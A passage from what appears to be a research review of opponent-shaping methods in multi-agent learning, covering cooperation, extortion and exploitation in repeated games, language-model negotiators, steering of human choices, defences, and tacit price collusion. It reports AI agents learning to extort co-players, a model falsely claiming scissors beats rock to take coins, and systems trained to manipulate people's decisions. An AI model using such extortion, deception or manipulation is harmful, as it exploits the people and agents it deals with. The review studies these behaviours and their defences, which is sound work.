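A low score could also have meant that the agents had simply learned to defect. To check this, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 simulated updates and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, so the policy was extortionate.

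Their remedy was to mix LOLA's gradient with the ordinary gradient against the co-player's actual policy. They needed none of the ordinary gradient with one or two simulated updates, but gave it a weight of 25% with three updates and 60% with 20 updates.

### Cleaning a shared river

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, where cooperation takes a sequence of moves rather than the single choice of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents move around a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Picking an apple earns a point, while cleaning the river earns nothing. Dirt keeps appearing in the river. Apples grow more slowly as it builds up, and stop growing when there are three dirty patches. The game starts with three, so neither agent can pick apples until one of them cleans. An agent can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

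The shaping agent got naive learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning. This left them with an unfair share of the work, but they still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods tested, because the river was cleaner and there were more apples.

In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents playing each other divided the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the other methods. The naive learners in these groups began as copies of the shaping agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too long. The result is therefore better evidence about steering competent agents than about steering beginners.

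### Varied partners can replace naive learners

COALA-PG needs long series of games against co-players that update on a known schedule. Weis and colleagues, whose frozen model was extorted in the experiment described earlier, found that a much simpler training set-up also produces cooperation. Each agent played the same 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which.

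The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 runs with different random starts. This happened with both predictive policy improvement and advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method that treats co-players as part of the environment. Neither method contains a shaping term or needs a separate group of naive learners.

The fixed strategies can replace the naive learners, even though they never learn, because playing against unknown strategies teaches an agent to adapt within each game. This adaptation leaves the agent open to extortion, as it did the frozen model. Every learning agent is in this position, so they end up trying to extort each other.

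Weis and colleagues tested that last step separately. They took two models that had learned to extort the frozen model and trained them against each other. Within each game, the models drew each other towards cooperation, and the weight updates then reinforced the more cooperative behaviour.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, agents trained only against each other, with no preliminary training on the fixed strategies, and ended in mutual defection. In the other, agents met the full range of co-players, but at the start of each game the researchers gave them either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a flag for another learning agent. These agents also ended in mutual defection. The second control is more informative because it changed only what the agents knew. An agent that already knows its co-player's strategy doesn't need to learn to infer it.

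This result is slightly discouraging for anyone who hopes that clearly identified agents will cooperate better. But I would not expect identification to have the same effect in a real market, because a company name reveals far less than a strategy's exact probabilities, and a lasting identity also lets an agent build a reputation, which these experiments didn't include.

### Language models trained to reciprocate

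All the agents so far were small networks trained from scratch. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that large language models can still learn to defect, even though their earlier training included a great deal of text about fairness and cooperation. The researchers trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first cooperated more than greedy players would, but this extra cooperation disappeared as training went on.

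In Trust-and-Split, the most elaborate of the three games, the players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

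If both players ask for all the coins, each gets five. Those are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. The winning hand changes from round to round, so both players gain from this over time. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

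Piche and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model using Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help the co-player after a good history and actions that hurt it after a bad one. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game, Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, the players divide several kinds of items, know each other's valuations and cannot send messages. Where two numbers appear, the first belongs to the first player named.

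| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and unconditional cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

A greedy agent scores very well against an unconditional cooperator, but an Advantage Alignment agent's co-player does better by cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent scores 30.0 points against an Advantage Alignment agent, while a second Advantage Alignment agent scores 41.6. An Advantage Alignment agent also loses little to a greedy one, scoring only 1.3 points less than it would if it were greedy too. Advantage Alignment agents do take some advantage of co-players that never retaliate,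 as the last row shows.

A stronger test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit the finished model. Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment model and trained another model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new model learned to cooperate. When they instead trained a model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, the new model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-OSS-120B ran with low reasoning effort, so the trick might not work on a model that reasons for longer.

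Reciprocity was hard to get in other ways. Instructions to play in the style of tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games. Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run turned greedy. The average score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about the greedy level, when the models did not also practise against older versions of themselves.

Even the full method failed in two of eight runs, where the agents became greedy. It has also worked only on Qwen models so far. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another developer, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. The method still needs the co-player's advantages, but only during training, so a company can supply them by training a model against copies of itself.

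### Shared resources and climate investment

Advantage Alignment has also done well in games with more players. In the apple-harvesting game described earlier, Duque and colleagues put five copies of their trained agent in a group with two greedy agents. On a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and a baseline trained for a billion steps scores about 1, the best alternative scored 0.94 and the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63. They kept more of the bushes alive for longer. However, their score comes from the best of 10 training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

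*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, which benefits all the companies. Investors decide which companies to fund.

With its original settings, the simulation was hardly a social dilemma. Even investors who cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental scores made little difference. The researchers therefore multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70. A dilemma exists only when the spending is worthwhile for the group but not for the company that pays. At very low effectiveness, the spending is a waste for everyone, and at very high effectiveness, even a selfish company would pay for it.

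In the modified simulation, the Advantage Alignment agents produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared. They reduced climate risk to the same final level as the other agents did but spent less, because they shared the cost and spent when risk was rising. Capital was also spread more evenly among the companies. Training ordinary agents to maximise everyone's combined reward stopped working well once there were more than two companies and two investors.

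The researchers' explanation for this success is that the agent's predictions lag behind its improving play early in training, so most rounds seem to go better than expected. Advantage Alignment treats this as a good history and favours actions that help others, whatever those others have done. Some of the cooperation therefore comes from a prediction error rather than reciprocity. By the same reasoning, an agent whose rewards were falling faster than it predicted would become more hostile than its co-players deserved. Nobody has tested this, but it could matter for agents that keep learning through a market downturn.

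The study is weak evidence about independent agents in real economies because one network controlled all the companies, another controlled all the investors, and the training process had access to everyone's rewards. Because of the 70-fold change, we also can't use the results to estimate how much real companies should spend on the climate.

### Groups of three to five players

The five harvesting agents were copies of each other, and the companies in the climate simulation shared a network. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested a harder case, in which shaping agents play alongside several naive learners that each update separately. It extended Shaper to groups of three, four and five players in four games.

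Groups with a single shaping agent usually earned more total reward than groups of naive learners. The advantage shrank as the number of players grew and disappeared in some of the larger games. The shaping agent exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but had mixed success at this with more players.

A lone shaping agent may have more trouble encouraging cooperation in larger groups because each co-player has less effect on what it does. In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose the shaping agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its co-players that cooperated in the last round. With one co-player, that player's cooperation earns it 2 points in return, for a net gain of 1. With two co-players, each one's cooperation raises that probability by only half as much, so it earns 1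 point back and gains nothing overall. With four, it earns back half a point, for a net loss of half a point. A more sophisticated rule could do better, but the agent would still have to reward or punish everyone with the same move.

Whether adding more shaping agents raised the group's total reward depended on the game. In Snowdrift, everyone benefits if at least one player clears a blocked road. More shaping agents raised the total by making it easier to push that work onto a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shaping agents. Once they were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the group did worse.

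Games that required a majority to cooperate were the hardest. In the five-player Stag Hunt, each hunter gives up 3 points, and the hunt succeeds only if at least three players take part. With exactly three hunters, each nets 0.6 points, while the two players who stay behind get 3.6 each. With two hunters, both lose 3 points. Hunting is therefore risky, and staying behind is tempting if enough others hunt. Two shaping agents coordinated in the three-player version, where one cooperated and the other defected. Shaping agents failed to coordinate in larger groups, even though those in each group had trained together.

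### Would a world of shaping agents cooperate?

The developers of M-FOS were more optimistic, arguing in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social". Their evidence was that M-FOS agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 a round in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns −1. In the Coin Game, they earned 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for a pair of naive learners.

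This seems to contradict Meulemans and colleagues' finding that shaping agents stay in mutual defection without naive learners, but the two results are consistent given how the agents trained. Lu and colleagues phased out the naive learners gradually, so their agents could learn to extort before they had to deal with each other. The same order of events led to cooperation in Meulemans and colleagues' experiment with two extorters. The score of −1.01 is therefore good evidence that shaping agents can cooperate after a period with naive learners, but not evidence about agents that never had such a period.

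The prediction also extends well beyond the games it is based on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS agents could see both players' policies. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the M-FOS rule to networks that saw only past moves, those agents defected even in mixed groups. Every M-FOS game had only two players, and when Souly and colleagues tested larger groups, a majority of shaping agents worsened outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation article lists the stability of M-FOS agents playing each other as an open question, and reports that M-FOS extorts weaker learners unless its reward includes the other player's.

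The prediction is probably wrong in general, but it could hold if shaping agents spread slowly through a market full of naive learners. The early shaping agents would then train in the kind of mixed group that produces cooperation. Agents developed later, only against other shaping agents, might never learn to cooperate. Their developers could guard against this by keeping naive learners in the training pool after they have disappeared from the market, or by training against varied fixed strategies, as Weis and colleagues did. Both remedies have worked only in small two-player games, and the first produces agents that can also extort.

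## When steering leads to exploitation

Extortion works because the victim earns more by going along with it than by resisting. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can extort another using only four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. AI agents have since learned the same strategy on their own, and in one experiment an agent left its co-player worse off than extortion could.

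### The arithmetic of extortion

Press and Dyson use the standard payoffs for the game. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An extorter that wants three times as much of the gains from cooperation as its co-player can follow the rule in the second column of this table.

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change in the extorter's cooperation | Extorter's gain over 1, minus 3 times the co-player's |
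|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extorter ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. It earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The co-player earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Compared with mutual defection, which gives each player 1, the extorter gains 30/11 and the co-player gains 10/11, a ratio of 3 to 1.

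The ratio holds however the co-player behaves, and the last two columns show why. The third column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over a long game these differences average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extorter's average gain over mutual defection is therefore exactly three times the co-player's.

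A co-player can increase its own payoff only by increasing the extorter's by three times as much. If it has been defecting constantly and tries cooperating once, it loses 1 in that round, but the extorter then sometimes cooperates in return, which gains the co-player 28/13, or about 2.15, on average. Learning by small improvements therefore leads it to cooperate more. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against a harsher extorter with a factor of 5, and repeated the simulation with ten different ways of weighting the learner's steps. Each time, the learner ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59, while the extorter earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

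The extorter can only demand so much, because as the extortion factor grows, the extorter's score approaches 13/3 and the co-player's falls towards 1, where the co-player no longer has any reason to cooperate. A longer memory doesn't help the co-player. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy with a short one.

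A related set of rules fixes the co-player's average score. For example, an agent that cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes in the table gives its co-player an average of 2, whatever the co-player does. Other probabilities can fix the average anywhere from 1 to 3. By switching slowly between such rules, an agent could reward its co-player for some arbitrary feature of the co-player's last 1,000 moves, in effect setting the co-player's reward function.

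### M-FOS learns to extort

Press and Dyson derived extortion algebraically, whereas M-FOS learned it by maximising its own reward. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which the co-player had the unusual advantage of seeing, before each episode, the policy M-FOS was about to play. The co-player then took a thousand gradient steps to find a near-best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 a round, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2. The two players' scores lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under extortion.

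If the co-player cooperated in every round, M-FOS must have cooperated in 71% of them to score −0.71. The co-player would then have averaged about −1.58. Compared with mutual defection, M-FOS would have gained 1.29 and the co-player 0.42, again a ratio of about 3 to 1.

An ordinary naive learner did worse than extortion alone can explain. It averaged −2.14 while M-FOS averaged −0.51, although the learner could have secured at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner took only one gradient step per episode, so it was always adapting to the policy M-FOS had just dropped. A faster learner would have avoided the loss caused by this switching but would still have been extorted.

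M-FOS also exploited LOLA agents, but less reliably. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With one method, M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. With the other, they scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to what mutual cooperation would give them. M-FOS exploited naive learners with both methods.

The Cooperative AI Foundation article on M-FOS contrasts the agent's extortion with Milinski's research on people, which found that a significant minority play generously when everyone has equal incentives but turn to extortion when offered something extra, such as a job. M-FOS extorted without any extra incentive. The comparison has limited value, though, because an agent trained only to maximise its reward has no habit of generosity to overcome.

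### Exploitation between language models

In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues published ShapeLLM, a method that adapts the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both players were again copies of Gemma 2, in a version with about two billion parameters. They played five episodes in a row, and, as with Shaper, only the naive learner updated its weights between episodes. Both players' prompts included the last round's moves, but the shaping agent's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which served the same purpose as Shaper's recurrent memory.

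After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates earns about 4 points, and mutual cooperation earns each player about 3. The scores imply that the learner cooperated almost always and the shaping agent in only 3% or 4% of rounds. This is harsher than extortion, because an extorter has to leave its victim with at least the 1 point that mutual defection gives. It would therefore have to cooperate in at least a third of the rounds and could earn no more than about 3.67.

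The learner settled for 0.10 when defecting would have earned it at least 1, and the course of training suggests a possible reason. The shaping agent first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and only then reduced it slowly towards zero. By that time the learner may have been trying defection too rarely to discover that it earned more. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and a learner that kept experimenting might have escaped exploitation.

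In matching pennies, the shaping agent wins when the two choices match. It matched the learner almost every time, even though heads and tails came up equally often. The players choose simultaneously, so the learner must have become predictable from one round to the next. In Chicken, two naive learners always settled into a pattern where one of them swerved, but it could be either one. Early in training, the shaping agent stopped swerving, and the learner swerved instead.

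The same algorithm had the opposite effect in the stag hunt. Hunting stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it, while hunting hare is safe. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare. With a shaping agent, every run ended with both players hunting stag and earning the maximum reward. The shaping agent's objective was no kinder, but in this game it could gain nothing at the learner's expense.

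The results held when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts, and when the learner started with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of cooperating. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode didn't make it a successful exploiter, so extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. The evidence covers only one small model playing two-player games with two options. The agents answered with a single word-fragment each round and couldn't negotiate, threaten or explain themselves. Larger models might be harder to exploit or better at exploiting, but these experiments don't show which.

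### Why a good record of decisions isn't enough

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the theory of no-regret learners, which are algorithms designed to do well against unpredictable opponents, and shows that many are still open to exploitation. Regret is a standard measure of how much more a learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the other player does.

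The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn on average by committing to a mix of actions when a rational follower knows the mix and chooses its best reply. A learner is manipulable if some leader can keep earning more than this against it.

Hartline's example uses a game like the following, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
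| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down against Right, but a rational follower who expects Down plays Mid, and the leader loses 2. Right is the follower's best reply only if the leader plays Up at least half the time, and then the leader's average payoff against Right is zero or less. The Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the follower is a learner that always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far. Over 2,000 rounds, the leader plays Up for the first 1,000 and Down for the rest. At the halfway point, Left would have earned the learner 100 in total, Mid −1,000 and Right 0, so the learner is playing Left. After the leader switches to Down, Left's lead disappears in 100 rounds and the learner moves to Right. The leader then earns 2 in each of the remaining 900 rounds, for a total of 1,800. This averages 0.9 a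 round over all 2,000 rounds, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

Mid would have earned the learner 1 in each of those 900 rounds, but the learner ignores it because of the 1,000 bad rounds before. Yet the learner's regret is zero, because it earned 0 overall and no single action would have earned more than 0 across the full 2,000 rounds. Standard algorithms such as exponential weights, which gradually favour actions with better past totals, make essentially the same mistake.

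The mistake shows up in the learner's swap regret, which measures what it would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. This learner would have earned 900 more points by playing Mid whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round. A learner with vanishing swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played Right. That record is empty when the learner first switches to Right, and Mid immediately looks better.

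Hartline gives a proof, following earlier work by Deng and colleagues, that this protection is general in games where both players know the payoffs. If the learner's swap regret is r per round, the leader can average at most

Stackelberg value + C × r,

where C is a constant that depends on the game. As r vanishes, so does the leader's advantage. Building such a learner isn't exotic either. One method runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each available action and combines their recommendations.

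C can be very large, however. Suppose the leader gains 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner loses 0.01 by choosing Left over Right when the leader plays Up, and is indifferent when the leader plays Down. The leader can then earn 0.5 a round even if the learner's swap regret is just 0.005 a round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner loses too little from its mistakes to correct them quickly. Games with private information or several moves in sequence need stronger conditions still. Hartline reports a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can take a buyer's entire benefit from trading if the buyer runs an algorithm of the exploitable kind.

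In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner that chooses between cooperating and defecting each round can't be extorted, but it can't be led into cooperation either. Regret compares actions within each round while holding the other player's moves fixed, and by that measure defecting always has the higher payoff, so the learner must end up defecting nearly all the time. Press and Dyson's extorter exploits learners that instead adjust how they respond to the other player over a long game, and this same responsiveness makes reciprocity possible.

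### How much can a strategist take in a zero-sum game?

The leader's total gain in Hartline's game grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a leader's gain can't grow that fast against a no-regret learner, because the leader's winnings above the value of the game can't exceed the learner's regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A smaller gain is still possible, and *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) found it across a whole family of learning algorithms, including exponential weights.

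Penalty kicks show how a learner can be exploited. A goalkeeper wins 1 point from the kicker by diving to the correct side and loses 1 otherwise. The keeper learns by slightly favouring the side that has earned more points so far, and dives left half the time when the two sides are equal. The kicker first shoots left. Under exponential weights with a step size of 0.1, the keeper then dives left about 55% of the time, so the kicker shoots right and earns 0.1 points on average. This makes the two sides equal again, and the kicker repeats the pair. Although the kicks split evenly between left and right, the kicker averages about 0.05 points a kick in a game where both players would average zero if they played optimally.

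A smaller step size reduces this gain but makes the learner slower to abandon bad actions, which a strategist can exploit just by waiting. For a game of T rounds, the learner's best compromise is a step size of about 1/√T. The strategist's total gain is then on the order of √T, so its average gain per round is smaller in longer games.

Real learners rarely see exact payoffs, but this noise does not always protect them from manipulation. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis analyzed its effect mathematically for learners whose step size also shrinks over time. Under their conditions, noise and shrinking steps limit a strategist who plays the same fixed mix throughout to a bounded total gain. A strategist who varies its play can still gain on the order of √T over T rounds with the usual step-size schedule, even though it never sees the noise. Under some slower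 schedules, random errors that accumulate from round to round can reduce this gain, because they push the learner into nearly fixed choices that barely respond to new evidence.

These results assume that the strategist knows the game and the learner's update rule. One of the two strategies for exploiting a noisy learner also requires a good estimate of the learner's average response. M-FOS and ShapeLLM worked without such knowledge, but they needed extensive training. A company can therefore make exploitation harder, but not impossible, by keeping its learning algorithm secret.

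### Steering people

People learn from rewards too. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used machine learning to steer people's choices in a task. They couldn't train an algorithm on volunteers for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so they first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices. They then froze that network, trained a second system to steer it, and tested the second system on new volunteers recruited online.

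In the simplest task, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. The system decided in advance which squares would carry a reward in each round, and tried to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. The 157 volunteers still picked the target 70% of the time. The system placed the other square's rewards mostly in rounds when people were unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen. It also rewarded the target often at first, then less often once the habit had formed.

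The strategy depended on whom the system had practised against. A version trained on a simple learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but succeeded only 58% of the time against the imitation of human players. The version built for people succeeded 55% of the time against the simple algorithm. A manipulator needs a fairly accurate model of whoever it is trying to steer, and data from ordinary behaviour was enough to build one for people.

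In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system chose only the order of the symbols and received no information about how each person was responding. Even with this limited control, it modestly increased errors, to an average of 11.7 from 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task is closest to the experiments on AI agents, because the system played the game with the volunteer. In each of ten rounds, the volunteer received 20 units and chose how much to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the system, which could return all, some or none of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

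The selfish version repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version also built trust with high repayments, but later returned amounts that evened out the earnings. If someone invested 10 units, it typically returned around 30% of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20. The gap between the players' totals was significantly smaller with the fair version than with the other two. The selfish and fair versions used the same training method and model of human behaviour, and differed only in their objective.

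All this happened in short online games played for small payments. People with more at stake, or who met the same system again, might become wary. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since adapted the choice and trust tasks to stress-test language models, on the grounds that accuracy tests often don't measure whether a model withstands manipulation.

### Refusing to deal

The simplest defence is to stop playing, but whether that makes sense depends on the alternatives. A victim of Press and Dyson's extorter earns 1.91 a round, so it gains by leaving if it can find a fair partner and earn 3, but loses if its only other option is worth 1. A business that depends on one dominant platform or supplier may have no better offer. When neither side has an alternative, leaving hurts the extorter more than the victim. This gives the victim some bargaining power, but only if the extorter notices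 and adjusts.

The victim also has to recognise the exploitation. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a strategy is extortionate by definition only if its probabilities of cooperation satisfy a precise algebraic relationship. An agent that sees only moves can estimate those probabilities, but its estimates won't satisfy the relationship exactly. The worst exploitation in the experiments doesn't fit the definition anyway, because M-FOS kept switching policies against the naive learner and ShapeLLM's shaping agent hardly cooperated at all.

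A cruder test could catch both of those cases. An agent could compare its average reward with the reward it could guarantee by always defecting, and switch to defection if it had earned less for some time. ShapeLLM's victim would have noticed that its 0.10 was well below the guaranteed 1. The test would miss true extortion, which always leaves the victim with more than the guaranteed reward, and it has not been tried in these experiments.

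The Cooperative AI Foundation article also suggests letting agents report exploitation to a trusted enforcement body. Victims would then not have to act alone, but the body would face the same problem of deciding what counts as exploitation.

### Punishing at a cost

A victim can stay in the game and refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. With Press and Dyson's numbers, in each round of mutual defection the victim earns 0.91 less and the extorter 2.73 less than if the victim had accepted the extortion. If ten rounds of refusal lead the extorter to cooperate fairly, the victim then earns 3 a round instead of 1.91, and recovers its losses after nine more rounds.

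Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so rejecting it makes sense only if the proposer might offer more next time. They distinguish a player who only adjusts its strategy to raise its own score from one who realises that the other player can also change strategy. The first kind never rejects an offer, because every rejection lowers its score. They add that rejection is also useless against an extorter whose strategy is fixed.

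The effect of refusing an exploitative agent's demands depends on whether the agent is still learning. A model with fixed weights and no memory won't change in response, though its developer might change it in the next release after losing business. An extorter that is still learning is more open to pressure, and two such extorters can push each other into cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that, in evolving populations, an advantage gained by recognising opponents won't last, because opposing strategies evolve to counteract the recognition.

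Some people will accept a loss to punish an extorter. The Cooperative AI Foundation article reports that M-FOS's artificial co-players did not, with the possible exception of other M-FOS agents. One would expect this of naive learners.

### Building stronger learners

Developers could also train agents against M-FOS or similar methods before releasing them. Some evidence supports this approach. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment resisted exploitation when Piche and colleagues trained new agents to exploit them. But M-FOS defeated LOLA, which shows that awareness of other agents' learning isn't always enough protection. More advanced versions of M-FOS would probably be able to exploit M-FOS itself, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation article.

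If safety depends on staying ahead in this way, it will depend partly on money. The article warns that rising computing costs could widen inequalities in access to AI. A large company could afford to train its purchasing agent against thousands of simulated manipulators, while a small supplier might rely on a cheap agent trained against none. The large company could also use its computing power to find the supplier's weaknesses.

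Algorithms with low swap regret are a less demanding option for agents that repeatedly pick from a short list of actions, such as a set of prices, because they need no practice against manipulators. They are harder to apply to a language model that negotiates in free text, because the possible messages are practically endless and each one affects what comes next.

### Giving the shaping agent a shared reward

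The remaining approach is to change the shaping agent's objective. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS to maximise the average reward of both players, it used the same ability that had produced extortion to lead every type of co-player they tested into full mutual cooperation, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation article.

Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a similar change, in which ShapeLLM's shaping agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. The problem was that this moved the game's equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaping agent cooperates and its co-player defects. When the co-player defects, the pair's total payoff is about 4 if the shaping agent cooperates and 2 if it defects too. Punishing a defector therefore lowers the shaping agent's own reward, so the co-player has no reason to stop defecting.

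M-FOS had the same incentive, since cooperating with a defector also raises the pair's total reward in its version of the game. But mutual cooperation raises the total further, so an agent that looks far enough ahead can gain by punishing defection now to teach its co-player to cooperate later. M-FOS could plan over 100 episodes and, in these games, read and set policies directly, while ShapeLLM had five episodes and a short text summary. These differences may explain why the shared reward worked for M-FOS but not for ShapeLLM, though no experiment has compared them under the same conditions.

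Garcia Segura and colleagues improved their shaping agent's reward by raising its payoff for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs, which they left unchanged. The agent then did better by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive learner earned 2.86 a round, up from 0.10. The shaping agent's score of 5.88 includes the increase in its payoff, so it isn't comparable to the naive learner's score.

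Unlike the other defences, a shared reward works only if the owner of the stronger agent adopts it and gives up the profits of exploitation. Someone would have to require this or make it worthwhile. A shared reward also protects only the players whose rewards it includes. For two competing sellers, it would be their joint profit, and the easiest way to raise that may be to charge their customers more.

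## How cooperation among sellers harms buyers

In the games described so far, cooperation counted as a success if the agents earned more. When the agents are sellers, this measure leaves out their customers, who pay higher prices when the sellers cooperate but are not players in the game.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 4 per unit, and each can charge 7 or 9. Of 100 buyers, 80 would pay up to 10 and 20 would pay up to 8. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. In each cell below, the seller's profit comes first and the rival's second.

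| | Rival charges 9 | Rival charges 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 9 | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| Seller charges 7 | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

If both sellers charge 7, all 100 buyers buy, and each seller makes 3 on each of 50 sales, or 150 in total. If both charge 9, the 20 buyers with the lower limit drop out, and each seller makes 5 on each of 40 sales, or 200. A seller that charges 7 while its rival charges 9 makes 3 on all 100 sales, or 300. Each seller earns more by charging 7 whatever its rival does, but both earn more if they both charge 9 than if they both charge 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging 9.

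Mutual cooperation earns the sellers 100 more in total but costs the buyers 180. The 80 who still buy each pay 2 more, and the 20 who drop out each lose the 1 they would have gained by buying. The buyers lose 80 more than the sellers gain because the 20 who drop out each valued the product at 4 more than it cost to make.

Economists call 9 a supra-competitive price because it is above the level the sellers would reach if both competed fully. If the sellers sustain it by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication, they are engaging in tacit collusion.

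### Who pays for the restraint

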